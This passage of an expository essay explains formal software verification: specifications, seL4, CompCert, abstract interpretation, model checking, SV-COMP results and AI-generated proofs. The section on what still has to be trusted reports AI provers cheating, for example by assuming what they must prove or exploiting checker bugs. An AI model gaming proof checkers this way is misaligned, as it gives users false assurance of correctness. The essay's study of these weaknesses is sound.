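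Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who co-wrote another of the proposals, replied that Dickson had misunderstood their aim. He claims that if a system really guarantees a property, a formal proof of this exists, and that writing it down has many benefits where practical. He does not expect formal methods to guarantee every safety property one might want. His claim about proofs is too strong in general. Checker, the program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1, never prints FIRE if the formal system it searches is consistent, yet that system contains no proof of this. But Omohundro is mainly concerned with systems that engineers design to be safe, and engineers who know why a design is safe have an argument they can try to formalise.

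Omohundro gives the example of bridges, which engineers design using equations, tables of material properties and design rules rather than by simulating every atom. They know under what conditions these methods apply. A proof assistant could check that a particular design follows the rules, so users would not have to trust the designer, which might be an AI system. Omohundro also notes that we can often prove limits on a system's behaviour without simulating it. For example, a weight bouncing on an ideal spring has constant total energy, so it can never go beyond a certain distance.

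These are good answers to the claim that a proof needs a complete simulation. But the bridge proof would show only that the design follows the rules, and our confidence in the rules comes from experience. In 1940, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had followed the accepted calculations, which treated the wind as a steady load and ignored the oscillations it could cause. The bridge would have passed a computer check of those calculations. Engineers have since corrected the rules, but we have no comparable rules for deciding whether an unfamiliar DNA sequence is harmful.

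### Testing and reviewing specifications

People can check a specification for mistakes in some of the same ways they check a program. The simplest is to try examples, including ones with incorrect outputs. Our first sorting specification accepts an empty output for the input 3, 1, which shows that something is missing.

Fonseca and colleagues automated a similar test with a tool that disables random parts of a function and checks whether the altered program still passes verification. If it does, either those parts were unnecessary or the specification doesn't require what they do. The tool found changes to three of IronFleet's functions that disabled the protection against repeated requests and still passed, after an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third. The search can therefore be slow, and somebody has to choose which functions to alter. The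 tool also cannot reveal a requirement that both the program and the specification leave out, because there is no code to disable.

Another method is to prove consequences of the specification. A correct sorting specification should let us prove that, if the input is not empty, the first number in the output is the smallest in the input. The proof fails if the specification says only that "the output is in order", because that allows an empty output. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single "add 1" could leave the counter at any value. No user of a counter would want this, so the proof exposed the missing requirement.

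It helps if the people who write such tests did not write the specification. IronFleet's developers already knew that their specification allowed repeated requests, but the researchers had expected it to forbid them, and this difference led to the warning in the code. McCarthy recommended stating the same requirement in more than one way, since a mistake in one version may then conflict with another. Both methods work less well when everyone involved shares an assumption. The designers of WPA2 and the researchers who analysed its handshake all overlooked what would happen if a device installed a key twice.

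Short specifications are easier to review, which is a large part of why verification is useful. A reader can check two lines about sorting more reliably than 200 lines of code. But shortening a specification can remove a necessary requirement. For example, "the output is in order" omits the requirement that the output be a rearrangement of the input, and many readers would not notice.

People usually find the remaining mistakes when they use the software. Hill wrote that users notice very quickly when software does not do what they need, though the repair may require extensive rewriting. Finding mistakes this way is tolerable for statistical or payroll software, where people can correct a wrong result afterwards. But if the specification for a DNA machine leaves out a dangerous virus, people may not discover the omission until it is too late to prevent harm.

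## What can be proved about a program written to be verified?

A programmer who wants a guarantee has an easier task than someone who must judge arbitrary programs, because the programmer can choose to write one whose behaviour can be proved.

### Choosing a program that has a proof

Euclid's algorithm finds the largest whole number that divides both a and b. Its precondition is that a is greater than 0 and b is at least 0.

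```
while b > 0 do
    r := the remainder when a is divided by b
    a := b
    b := r
return a
```

Starting from 48 and 18, the pair becomes 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, so the answer is 6.

A remainder is smaller than the number we divide by, so b shrinks on every pass. It cannot go below 0, so the loop must stop. When we divide b by a smaller number, the remainder is less than half of b, so every two passes cut b by more than half. For 64-bit numbers, the loop therefore stops within 128 passes.

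The answer is right because each pass preserves the common divisors of the pair. The remainder r is a minus some multiple of b, so any number that divides a and b also divides r, and any number that divides b and r also divides a. Every number divides 0, so when b reaches 0, the largest common divisor is a.

Here is a loop of about the same length:

```
while n > 1 do
    if n is even then n := n/2
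    else n := 3n + 1
```

This is the loop from the Collatz conjecture, and nobody has proved that it stops for every n. n can rise as well as fall. Starting from 27, it climbs to 9,232 and takes 111 passes to reach 1. If the loop always stops, the number of remaining passes falls with each pass, but we cannot use this to prove that the loop stops without first knowing that the number is finite.

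Programmers rarely need a loop like this. Someone who does can add a counter that ends the loop after a million passes. The new program always stops, but its specification has to allow "gave up" as an answer.

### Type systems and total languages

Some programming languages build in such restrictions. A type system assigns each expression a type, such as "number" or "text", and the compiler rejects any program that breaks the rules for combining types. If the type system is sound, a program that the compiler accepts will never add a number to text.

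The price is that the compiler also rejects some harmless programs. Many type systems reject this one:

```
if 1 = 1 then x := 5 else x := "five"
return x + 1
```

It would always return 6, but the two branches give x different types. No type system can avoid every loss of this kind, for the same reason that no procedure can decide whether programs like Alarm print FIRE.

In Lean and Rocq, a type can express a whole specification, such as "a function that returns its input list sorted, with each number appearing as often as before". To give a function this type, a programmer must supply both the code and a proof that it meets the specification, and the type checker checks the proof.

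Other languages accept only total programs, which stop with an answer on every input. A common rule lets a function call itself only on a smaller part of its input, such as a list without its first element. Euclid's algorithm does not fit this rule, so the programmer has to add a short proof that the remainder is smaller than b. A proof assistant has to reject functions that might not stop, because they can make false statements provable. If it accepted f(n) = f(n) + 1 as the definition of a function on whole numbers, we could subtract f(n) from both sides and prove 0 = 1.

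A total language cannot express every total program. In particular, it cannot express its own interpreter, a program that runs any program in the language. If it could, we could use the interpreter to write a program that has to output its own output plus 1, as in Avigad's argument about proof systems.

Programmers can still use total functions in servers and operating systems, which are supposed to run forever. They usually write a total function that handles one request and repeat it in an outer loop. But knowing that a program is total is not enough to know what it does. Delayed always stops, but it may still print FIRE.

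### Refining a specification into code

For a large program, it helps to write several versions, from a simple description of what the program does to fast code, and prove that each does only what the one before it allows. This is called refinement. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from the seL4 operating-system kernel, whose scheduler decides which task runs next. The first version of the scheduler chooses any task that is ready to run, or lets the processor idle. The next searches queues of tasks from highest priority to lowest. The last is C code that manipulates pointers in memory.

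To prove that a detailed version refines a simpler one, we define a relation R between their states, such as "the queues contain exactly the tasks that are ready". We then show that whenever R holds and the detailed version takes a step, the simpler version can take a matching step after which R holds again. R is an invariant of the two versions running side by side. If R also holds at the start, every run of the detailed version matches a run that the simpler version allows. A proof that the simpler version never does something then applies to the code too.

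Some security properties do not carry over in this way. The top version of the scheduler may choose any task, so code that chose tasks based on a secret key would still refine it, even though an observer could learn about the key from those choices.

Programmers can also divide a proof by dividing the program. A routine that simplifies fractions can call Euclid's algorithm and divide both numbers by the result. The routine's proof relies on only one fact about the algorithm, that it returns the greatest common divisor. Programmers can therefore substitute a faster algorithm later, if they prove the same fact about it, without changing the routine or its proof. Some researchers want to build AI systems from proved parts in a similar way.

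This works only if the parts cannot interfere with each other in ways their theorems don't cover. Suppose two routines each read a shared counter, add 1 and write the total back. Each is correct alone. If they run at the same time and both read 5, both write 6, and one addition disappears. A proof about the combination has to cover every order in which their steps can occur, or the designer has to prevent the overlap.

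### Checking a proof that somebody else found

In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program finds the proof and the user only checks it. The user publishes a policy, for example that a program must never read memory outside an array of 100 entries. When a program arrives, the user's computer works out from the code what has to be true for the policy to hold. If an instruction reads entry i, then i must be between 0 and 99 whenever that instruction runs. The supplier's proof, which usually contains loop invariants, must prove these statements.

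The user doesn't need to trust the supplier. If an attacker changes the code on the way, the statements change with it. Then either the proof no longer holds and the user rejects the program, or it still holds and the altered program also obeys the policy.

Checking a formal proof is easy because it is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a checker goes through the list once. Somebody looking for a proof has to choose each step, and with ten plausible choices at every step, there are 10⁵⁰ ways to write 50 steps. There is also no general way to tell when to stop looking. If we could calculate a limit on the length of the shortest proof of any provable statement, we could decide the halting problem by checking every possible proof of "this program stops" up to that limit.

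The user's procedure works on any program, always stops, and is sound. It is compatible with Rice's theorem because it is not complete. It rejects every good program that arrives without a proof.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine everything else on the computer. The 2009 version of the seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which consists of individual machine instructions. Klein's team proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that the C code refines an abstract specification of what the kernel does.

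The kernel therefore never crashes and never enters an infinite loop while handling a request, provided the proof's assumptions hold. This is true whatever programs run on top of the kernel, even faulty or malicious ones, because the model allows a program to change everything it has access to in any way. Those programs do not have to be verified.

The team designed the kernel with the proof in mind. Device drivers run outside it. The kernel ignores interrupts from devices most of the time and checks for them only at a few chosen points, so the proof need not consider an interruption after every instruction. The programmers also avoided some features of C that are hard to reason about, such as jumps with "goto". These choices slowed the kernel only slightly. Passing a message between programs took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with hand-written assembly code.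 In 2009 the proof did not yet cover the fast path, the optimised code for passing messages, but Klein, Andronick and colleagues later reported its verification in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, including 9 spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The proof has about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, it covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines, leaving out the code that starts the kernel. Most of the work on the proof went into more than 150 invariants, which every kernel operation has to preserve.

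For this reason, even small changes can take a lot of work to verify. One new feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and took about a person-year to verify again. Changes that only made existing code faster took little work to verify.

Before the C proof began in earnest, student projects and an adaptation to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the code. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were simple slips, such as typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. An earlier stage of the proof had led to about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the more detailed one. About half of these changes corrected design mistakes.

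seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions on which the theorem depends. The hardware must work as the model describes. About 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version, 1,200 lines of start-up code and the handling of the processor's caches must all be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The original proof also assumed a correct compiler, but this is no longer necessary on some processors, because an automatic tool proves that the compiled code matches the C code. A separate theorem that secrets do not leak covers storage inside the kernel but not what an observer can learn from timing.

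### The CompCert compiler

CompCert is a compiler from C to assembly code that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues verified in Coq. Its main theorem is, roughly, that if CompCert accepts a program whose behaviour C fully defines, the assembly code behaves only in ways that the C program allows. Behaviour here means the inputs and outputs, and whether the run ends. A program that reads past the end of an array has no defined behaviour in C, so the theorem does not apply to it.

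CompCert compiles a C program to assembly code through a series of small translations, each with a proof that it preserves behaviour. This is possible even though no procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave the same, because CompCert makes one program from the other. The proofs apply to new programs, whatever those programs do. If somebody has proved that the C program never prints FIRE, the assembly code is guaranteed never to print it either, but a C program that prints FIRE on its billionth run will still do so after compilation.

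Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers*, compared verified and unverified compilers. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs and looked for cases where the same program gave different outputs when built with different compilers. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

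CompCert also had wrong-code bugs, but they were in parts that the proof did not cover. By early 2011 it was the only compiler in the study for which Csmith could no longer find wrong code, after about six years of processor time, according to a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). All the other compilers had bugs in the middle stages of translation, but CompCert, whose proof covers those stages, had none there.

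The difference later became harder to detect by testing. In two further runs of a million random programs each, CompCert made no detectable mistakes and the widely used compiler GCC made only one, after its developers had fixed many bugs that Csmith had found. Two million programs from one generator provide little evidence about programs that the generator would never produce, but CompCert's theorem covers those too.

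### Proofs written by AI models

The proof for one kernel of 8,700 lines took 20 person-years, and few projects can pay for that much work. In 2025 and 2026, AI models greatly reduced the labour such proofs require.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a machine-checked proof. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus find many proof steps automatically, while Lean leaves more of them to whoever writes the proof. Most programs needed fewer than 100 lines. When the researchers inspected a sample of successful answers, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language, so a success did not always mean the program did the intended task.

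Models then improved quickly. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to prove all 318 theorems in a library where earlier AI provers had managed barely one in eight. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, with 2,705 specifications across 43 collections of code whose parts depend on each other. Given 90 minutes for each collection, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 collections. The specifications it failed to prove often needed an invariant that applied across many parts of the code. Newer models now exist, so these figures probably understate what is possible.

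In five cases that Ye and colleagues examined, an agent also made its proofs easier by replacing an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one. It proved all 250 specifications for these programs, while agents that had to keep the original code proved only 201. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient, which the specifications allowed.

A simple program can also serve as the specification for a fast one. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents search for a faster version of a program and a proof that it is equivalent to the original. People can then run the faster version and read the simple one to understand what it does.

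Even as proofs become easier to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. An AI agent wrote several of the main theorems and proofs for *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which concerns a program that learns to recognise patterns. Lean checked the proofs, but a person still had to check that the theorems expressed the intended properties. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. They work for a company that sells verification, but the weak specifications in the 2025 benchmark support their argument.

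### What still has to be trusted

Besides the specification, users have to trust the proof checker and whatever connects the proved program to a real machine. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a data-compression program in Lean with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Such a proof does not cover the software that runs Lean programs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing a verified compression program with random inputs revealed a buffer overflow in that software, meaning a write beyond the memory set aside for some data.

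Proof checkers can have bugs too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug in Lean's checker, which could let it accept a proof of something false, and recommends extra tests before anyone relies on AI-generated proofs. A human author is unlikely to stumble on such a bug and build a proof around it, but a model that has learned to get proofs accepted might. Models also try simpler tricks, such as assuming what they have to prove. Of the specifications that the best agent in the Vero study failed to complete, the graders rejected 14% for cheating. A user should therefore check which axioms a proof relies on and that nobody has altered the theorem, and can also run a second, independent checker.

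Another way to reduce the trusted base is to prove properties of the machine instructions directly, so that the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports such a proof for a small program on the type of processor found in most PCs. The proof covers the whole run, including thousands of instructions of standard start-up code. It still assumes a particular processor model and no outside interference, and its specification allows the program to crash before its main part begins.

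### Programs found ready-made

Someone who receives a finished program cannot choose a version that is easy to prove. They also lack the author's reasons for thinking it works, which the text may not record, so they have to rediscover any invariants. The program may also contain a loop like the Collatz one or a deliberately hidden trigger.

Recent work shows that this is less of an obstacle for ordinary software than it used to be. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, describes how Claude proved properties of the compiled code of 123 existing open-source libraries. Claude proved that 239 test programs, which call functions in these libraries, exit normally without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details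 Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026), and the proofs contain about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

These libraries were far from arbitrary programs. Their developers had tried to prevent crashes, and years of automatic testing had removed many mistakes, so the code was often safe for a reason that Claude could find. Proving that a program won't crash is also a modest goal, since a program can always return the wrong answer without crashing. For one component, the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel, Claude also proved that the code agrees with a published standard, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

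Claude also changed some of the code to repair bugs it found along the way, so the proofs are about the repaired programs. Some other targets remained unproved. A person who has to judge a program exactly as it stands cannot repair it, and if the program violates its specification, it cannot be proved to meet it.

If we have a specification, an engineer or an AI model can write a replacement from scratch, with a proof that it meets the specification. But often the only description of what an old program should do is the program itself. We then have to prove that the replacement behaves the same way, which requires a proof about the old program. If the old program is Checker, Hello is an obvious replacement, but the proof system that Checker searches cannot prove the two equivalent unless that system is inconsistent.

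## What can be proved automatically about existing programs?

By Rice's theorem, a tool that answers a non-trivial behavioural question about arbitrary programs must sometimes give a wrong answer, run forever or answer "unknown". Designers can make the tool answer "unknown" when it reaches a time limit, so they choose between a tool that is sometimes wrong and one that sometimes answers "unknown".

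A sound analyser cannot always rule out a violation, and it usually raises an alarm at each line where it fails to do so. The alarm is false if the violation can never happen. A tool that raised an alarm at every line would be sound but useless, so designers aim to make false alarms rare on the programs people actually write.

### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s, runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. The simplest sets are intervals. If x is anywhere from 0 to 10, written [0, 10], then x + 5 is in [5, 15], so one calculation covers every possible value of x.

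To subtract one interval from another, the tool finds the smallest and largest possible results. For x − x, with x in [0, 10], these are 0 − 10 and 10 − 0, so it computes [−10, 10]. The tool has recorded only an interval for x, so it treats the two occurrences of x as if one could be 0 while the other is 10. The computed interval is still sound because it contains the true result, but if the specification requires the result to be 0, the tool raises a false alarm.

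The same thing happens if the program copies x into y and then computes x − y. A richer abstraction, called octagons, also records limits on the sum and difference of each pair of variables. After the copy, it records that x − y is 0, so the alarm disappears. This takes more computation, since 1,000 variables form 499,500 pairs.

For a loop, the tool looks for an interval that further passes cannot enlarge:

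```
i := 0
while i < 100 do
    i := i + 1
```

Before the first pass, i lies in [0, 0]. Allowing for a second pass gives [0, 1], and a third gives [0, 2]. The tool then replaces the growing bound with infinity, a step called widening, and tests the result, [0, ∞). No pass can take i out of this interval, so the tool has found an invariant. It can then tighten the interval to [0, 100], because only values below 100 enter the loop. Each bound can jump to infinity only once, so the analysis stops even if the program runs forever.

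For the summing program from the first section, interval analysis can prove that s is never negative, but not that s = n(n + 1)/2, because an interval cannot express a relation between two variables.

### Astrée and the Airbus A340

The best-known success of abstract interpretation is Astrée, an analyser for C programs that a team at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing in 2001. It checks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading outside an array or producing a number too big to store. According to the École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 has no such errors. It analysed the 132,000-line program in 80 minutes on a PC and raised no alarms, which amounts to a proof because Astrée is sound.

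The same team estimates that general-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10 to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a 1% rate would mean 1,000 alarms for a program with 100,000 operations, and an engineer would have to investigate each one. Astrée raises fewer false alarms because it specialises in control software that does not request extra memory while running and has no functions that call themselves, and because its developers added abstractions for patterns common in such software.

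One pattern is a test whose result the program stores and uses later:

```
B := (X = 0)
...
if B is false then Y := 1/X
```

Suppose a program divides by X only when B is false, and B is false only when X is not 0. The division is safe, but an analyser that keeps a separate interval for X would find 0 in it and raise a false alarm. Astrée avoids this by recording the relation between B and X. It cannot do so for every combination of variables, because control programs have thousands of true-or-false variables and each one doubles the number of combinations.

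Another pattern is the digital filter, which smooths a signal by mixing each new reading with earlier results. In one of the team's examples, each output includes 1.5 times the previous output minus 0.7 times the one before that. If the tool has recorded only that both lie in [−M, M], this part could be as large as 2.2M. The interval therefore more than doubles on every pass, and the tool has to report a possible overflow. The actual outputs stay small because of how successive outputs are related. With an abstraction designed for filters, Astrée finds that the output always lies between −1,327.05 and 1,327.05.

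Airbus also used Astrée on the flight-control software of the A380 before its maiden flight in 2005. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas report that the tool at first produces a few false alarms, which users must then eliminate by fine-tuning the analysis. Eliminating false alarms is harder for other kinds of software. A later version, AstréeA, handles programs whose parts run at the same time. *INS*, a project description from the French national research agency (ANR), reports that after four years of work AstréeA could analyse an avionics program of 1.6 million lines, but "with many alarms".

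The A340 proof covers only run-time errors, so a program that steered the aircraft the wrong way could pass the same analysis.

### Proving that a program stops

To prove that the summing loop stops, we used the quantity n − i, which falls on every pass and cannot go below 0. Such a quantity is a ranking function. Checking one is usually easy, but finding one can be hard, and sometimes no whole-number ranking function exists. Consider this loop:

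```
while x > 0 and y > 0 do
    if the user enters 1 then
        x := x - 1
        y := any whole number the user chooses
    else
        y := y - 1
```

The loop always stops, because the user can choose a new y only until x runs out. But suppose x is 2 and y is 1. The user can enter 1 and then set y to a million or any larger number, so there is no limit on how many passes may remain. A ranking function's value must be at least the number of remaining passes, so no whole number is large enough here.

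Modern termination provers combine several simple ranking functions with "or". For this loop, they can use the claim that between any two moments of the run, either x or y has fallen. If the user entered 1 at least once in between, x is lower; otherwise, y is lower.

The claim must hold across any number of passes, not just one. Suppose a loop alternates between lowering x while raising y and lowering y while raising x. If both start at 5, the first pass makes x 4 and y 6, the second returns both to 5, and the loop repeats forever. Each pass lowers one of the variables, but after two passes neither is lower than at the start.

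When the claim does hold across any number of passes, the loop must stop. If a run went on forever, we could label every pair of moments "x" or "y", according to which variable had fallen between them. Ramsey's theorem, a result in combinatorics, guarantees an infinite series of moments in which every pair has the same label. One variable would then keep falling without ever reaching 0, which is impossible for a whole number.

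A tool can build such a claim piece by piece. It might start with "x has fallen", search for a stretch of the run where that is false, and find one in which the user never enters 1. The tool then looks for a ranking function for that stretch alone, finds y, adds "or y has fallen" to the claim and checks again. If it instead finds a stretch that can repeat forever, it has proved that the program may never stop.

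By 2011, tools of this kind could automatically prove or disprove termination for Windows device drivers of moderate size. Drivers connect the operating system to hardware, and one that never returns control can freeze the computer. The tools could also prove that something eventually happens, known as a liveness property, such as "every call to lock is eventually followed by a call to unlock". They could handle at most about 30,000 lines of fairly simple code. When a program multiplied two variables, they typically treated the result as if it could be any number. This is sound, but it makes the tools return "unknown" for some programs that do stop.

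Many termination proofs also assume whole numbers of unlimited size. Under that assumption, a loop that adds 1 to i while i is at most 3 stops when i reaches 4. On the toy computer whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same loop never stops if 3 + 1 wraps round to 0.

### Model checking

In the simplest case, a model checker starts with the initial state of a finite system and adds every state the system can reach in one step. It repeats this from each new state until it finds a forbidden state or there are no new states to add. If it runs out of new states without finding a forbidden one, it has proved that the system never reaches a forbidden state.

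Model checking is especially useful for programs whose parts run at the same time. For example, when two routines each add 1 to a shared counter, their two reads and two writes can occur in six orders, and four of these lose an addition. A tester might run the program thousands of times without seeing the error, because one routine usually finishes before the other starts. A model checker tries every order and reports the exact steps that lead to the wrong total.

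To handle very large systems, model checkers use formulas that describe many states at once. For example, the formula "the first bit is 0" covers half of all states. For software, a tool often starts with a much smaller model that tracks only a few facts, such as whether a lock is held. If the model contains a path to a violation, the tool checks whether the real program can follow it. If the program cannot, the tool adds a fact to the model that excludes the path and searches again. This process may never finish on its own, in which case the tool stops at the user's time limit and returns "unknown".

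Bounded model checking covers only the first k steps of each run. A tool translates these steps into a formula and gives it to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If the solver finds an input that leads to a violation, we can run the program on it and see the violation. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the program is safe for k steps, but it may still violate its specification at step k + 1. A program that prints FIRE only on the 1,001st pass through a loop would pass a check of the first 1,000 passes.

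Sometimes the solver can also prove that no run lasts longer than k steps, which makes the check complete. Another way to cover longer runs is to prove that any k safe steps in a row must be followed by another safe step. Together with the check of the first k steps, this proves that the program is always safe. With k = 1, this method uses the same argument as a loop invariant.

### Triggers, false alarms and missed errors

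These tools can find some triggers that testing would almost certainly miss. If a program misbehaves only when x = 7,310,552,908,164,437,021, a solver can easily find that input because the number is in the program's text. But the program's author can hide the number by applying a cryptographic hash function to x and comparing the result with a stored value. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can work back from the result to the input, so the solver would probably run out of time.

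A sound tool then raises an alarm, since it cannot rule out the bad branch. It also flags Alarm, the program that runs M and then prints FIRE, unless it can prove that M never stops. A program with a hidden trigger therefore cannot pass a sound tool, however hard the trigger is to find, provided that the specification forbids what the branch does. Checking Volkswagen's engine software for run-time errors would not have revealed the switch to the dirtier mode, because the switch is not a run-time error.

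However, harmless programs also trigger these alarms. Programmers often add a branch that shuts the program down in a situation they believe can never arise, such as a damaged counter. If the specification forbids shutting down and the tool cannot prove that the counter is always valid, it raises an alarm. It may also raise one for Checker, which searches for a proof of 0 = 1, even if Checker is harmless. Rejecting every program that triggers an alarm is safe but excludes many good programs. People who have investigated hundreds of false alarms may start to ignore them and miss a real one.

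Many popular analysis tools reduce false alarms by reporting only the violations that seem most likely, so that programmers will take the reports seriously. As a result, they miss some errors. The Astrée team calls this "static testing" to distinguish it from verification. It is often the better choice for ordinary mistakes, because a short list of probable bugs is more useful than thousands of doubtful alarms. It offers little protection against a malicious author, who can run the same tool in advance and adjust the malicious code's trigger until no warning appears.

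### How much the tools can solve

The annual Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, gives the best overview of what automatic tools can do. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes 36,402 tasks on C programs, with up to 15 minutes of processor time for each. A tool gets 2 points for a correct proof and loses 32 for a wrong one. It gets 1 point for finding a real violation and loses 16 for a false alarm. In both cases, answering gains points on average only if the tool is right more than 94% of the time, so it is often better to answer "unknown".

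| What the tool has to decide | Tasks | Top-ranked tool | Solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the program can call a forbidden function | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 8,053 | 2 | 0 |
| Whether it uses memory safely | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 3,834 | 0 | 2 |
| Whether numbers can overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 6,700 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether it always stops | 2,146 | PROTON | 1,780 | 1 | 0 |
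| Various properties of real software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 1,920 | 0 | 0 |
| All C tasks | 36,402 | UAutomizer | 16,550 | 7 | 3 |

The best termination prover solved 83% of its tasks, but the top-ranked tool for real software systems solved 44%. CPAchecker solved 21,632 tasks, more than UAutomizer, but came second because the scoring weights each category equally and gives more points for proofs than for finding bugs.

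The overall winner's three wrong proofs show that a tool based on a sound method can still contain mistakes. Three in more than 16,000 is a very low rate for ordinary programs, but it is a less reliable guide to programs written to deceive the tool, because the people writing them could look for the cases it gets wrong.

Infer, a bug-finder that Facebook developed, scored −131,447 on the forbidden-function tasks, where a perfect score was 23,331. It took part without a development team's support, and the competition's scoring rules penalise missed errors far more heavily than a programmer looking for bugs would. The score is therefore a poor measure of how useful Infer is in its normal role, but it shows why a program isn't proved free of errors when a bug-finder gives no warnings.

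### Invariants suggested by AI models

Finding an invariant is often the hardest part of a proof, and AI models can suggest one without having to be trusted. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a sound verifier checks separately that the suggested invariant always holds and that the specification follows from it. If both checks succeed, the specification is proved. A false suggestion fails the first check and only wastes time. Better suggestions can therefore reduce false alarms without making it easier for a harmful program to pass.

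Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, give an example in which a good suggestion helps:

```
x := 0
y := 100
while y > 0 do
    x := x + 3
    y := y - 5
```

The claim is that x is greater than y when the loop ends. Interval analysis shows only that x is then at least 0 and y is between −4 and 0, which does not rule out both being 0. A conventional verifier proved the claim with an invariant that listed 21 cases. An AI model replaced that invariant with 5x + 3y = 300, which made verification twice as fast. Each pass adds 15 to 5x and subtracts 15 from 3y, so the sum stays the same. When y is 0 or less, 5x is at least 300, so x is at least 60 and therefore greater than y.

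Early results on harder programs were modest. Wei and colleagues tried their system on 866 competition tasks. With a limit of one minute per task, the best model's suggestions let UAutomizer solve 21 tasks that it could not solve alone. With a limit of 500 seconds, the gain fell to one task. They also examined 50 cases in which the verifier had run out of time and found that 19 of the suggested invariants repeated the claim to be proved.

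More recent systems show the model why a proof failed and let it try again. The agent in *Schwarz* (Ke, Wu and Li, 2026) can inspect the exact step where the solver got stuck and propose intermediate facts, which the checker must prove before the agent can use them. It solved 91.5% of 1,000 selected SV-COMP tasks, compared with 60.1% for CPAchecker, and the checker accepted no wrong answers. The programs averaged 1,427 lines. Because the researchers selected the tasks, the success rate may not carry over to the whole competition.

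Termination provers have improved in the same way. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, asked a language model to add a ranking function to each program, then checked that the function was valid and that the model had not changed the program's behaviour. They proved termination for 333 of 358 programs, 22 more than PROTON, the competition winner. All 358 programs had a single loop and were known to terminate.

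Small models can also learn the task, which matters to companies that do not want to send their code to an outside provider. King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, trained a model that can run on a consumer computer by showing it damaged invariants and the verifier's error messages. Training raised the share of 472 test programs that the model could verify on the first attempt from 8.1% to 50.8%.

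Asking an AI model whether a program is correct is much simpler, but it gives up the guarantee. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) reports a test on 206 Python programs with specifications. The model gave a definite verdict on every program but produced nothing that anyone could check. A sound Python verifier proved only 2% of them, even with an AI agent supplying the annotations it needed.

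## Which properties can be enforced on a program nobody has verified?

A sound analyser rejects Alarm because it cannot rule out that M stops and Alarm then prints FIRE. Someone who wants to run Alarm anyway can run it inside a small program that controls its output:

```
Enclosure(p, n):
    run p on n, one step at a time
    if the next step would make the output contain "FIRE" then
        stop p before that step
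```

The output contains no FIRE when a program starts, and the enclosure allows only steps that keep FIRE out. Because of this invariant, no program inside the enclosure ever prints FIRE. The proof concerns only the enclosure's few lines of code, but it covers every program p, including Checker and programs with hidden triggers, without anyone having to read p.

The enclosure turns p into a different program, which behaves like p until p is about to print FIRE. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the enclosure does not decide whether p would print FIRE. If Alarm runs for years without the enclosure stopping it, we still don't know whether M will ever stop.

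### Safety and liveness

Whether an enclosure can guarantee a property depends on what kind of property it is. In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished requirements that something bad never happens from requirements that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, stated the difference precisely:

- A property is a safety property if every run that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation can repair the violation.
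- A property is a liveness property if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still satisfy it.

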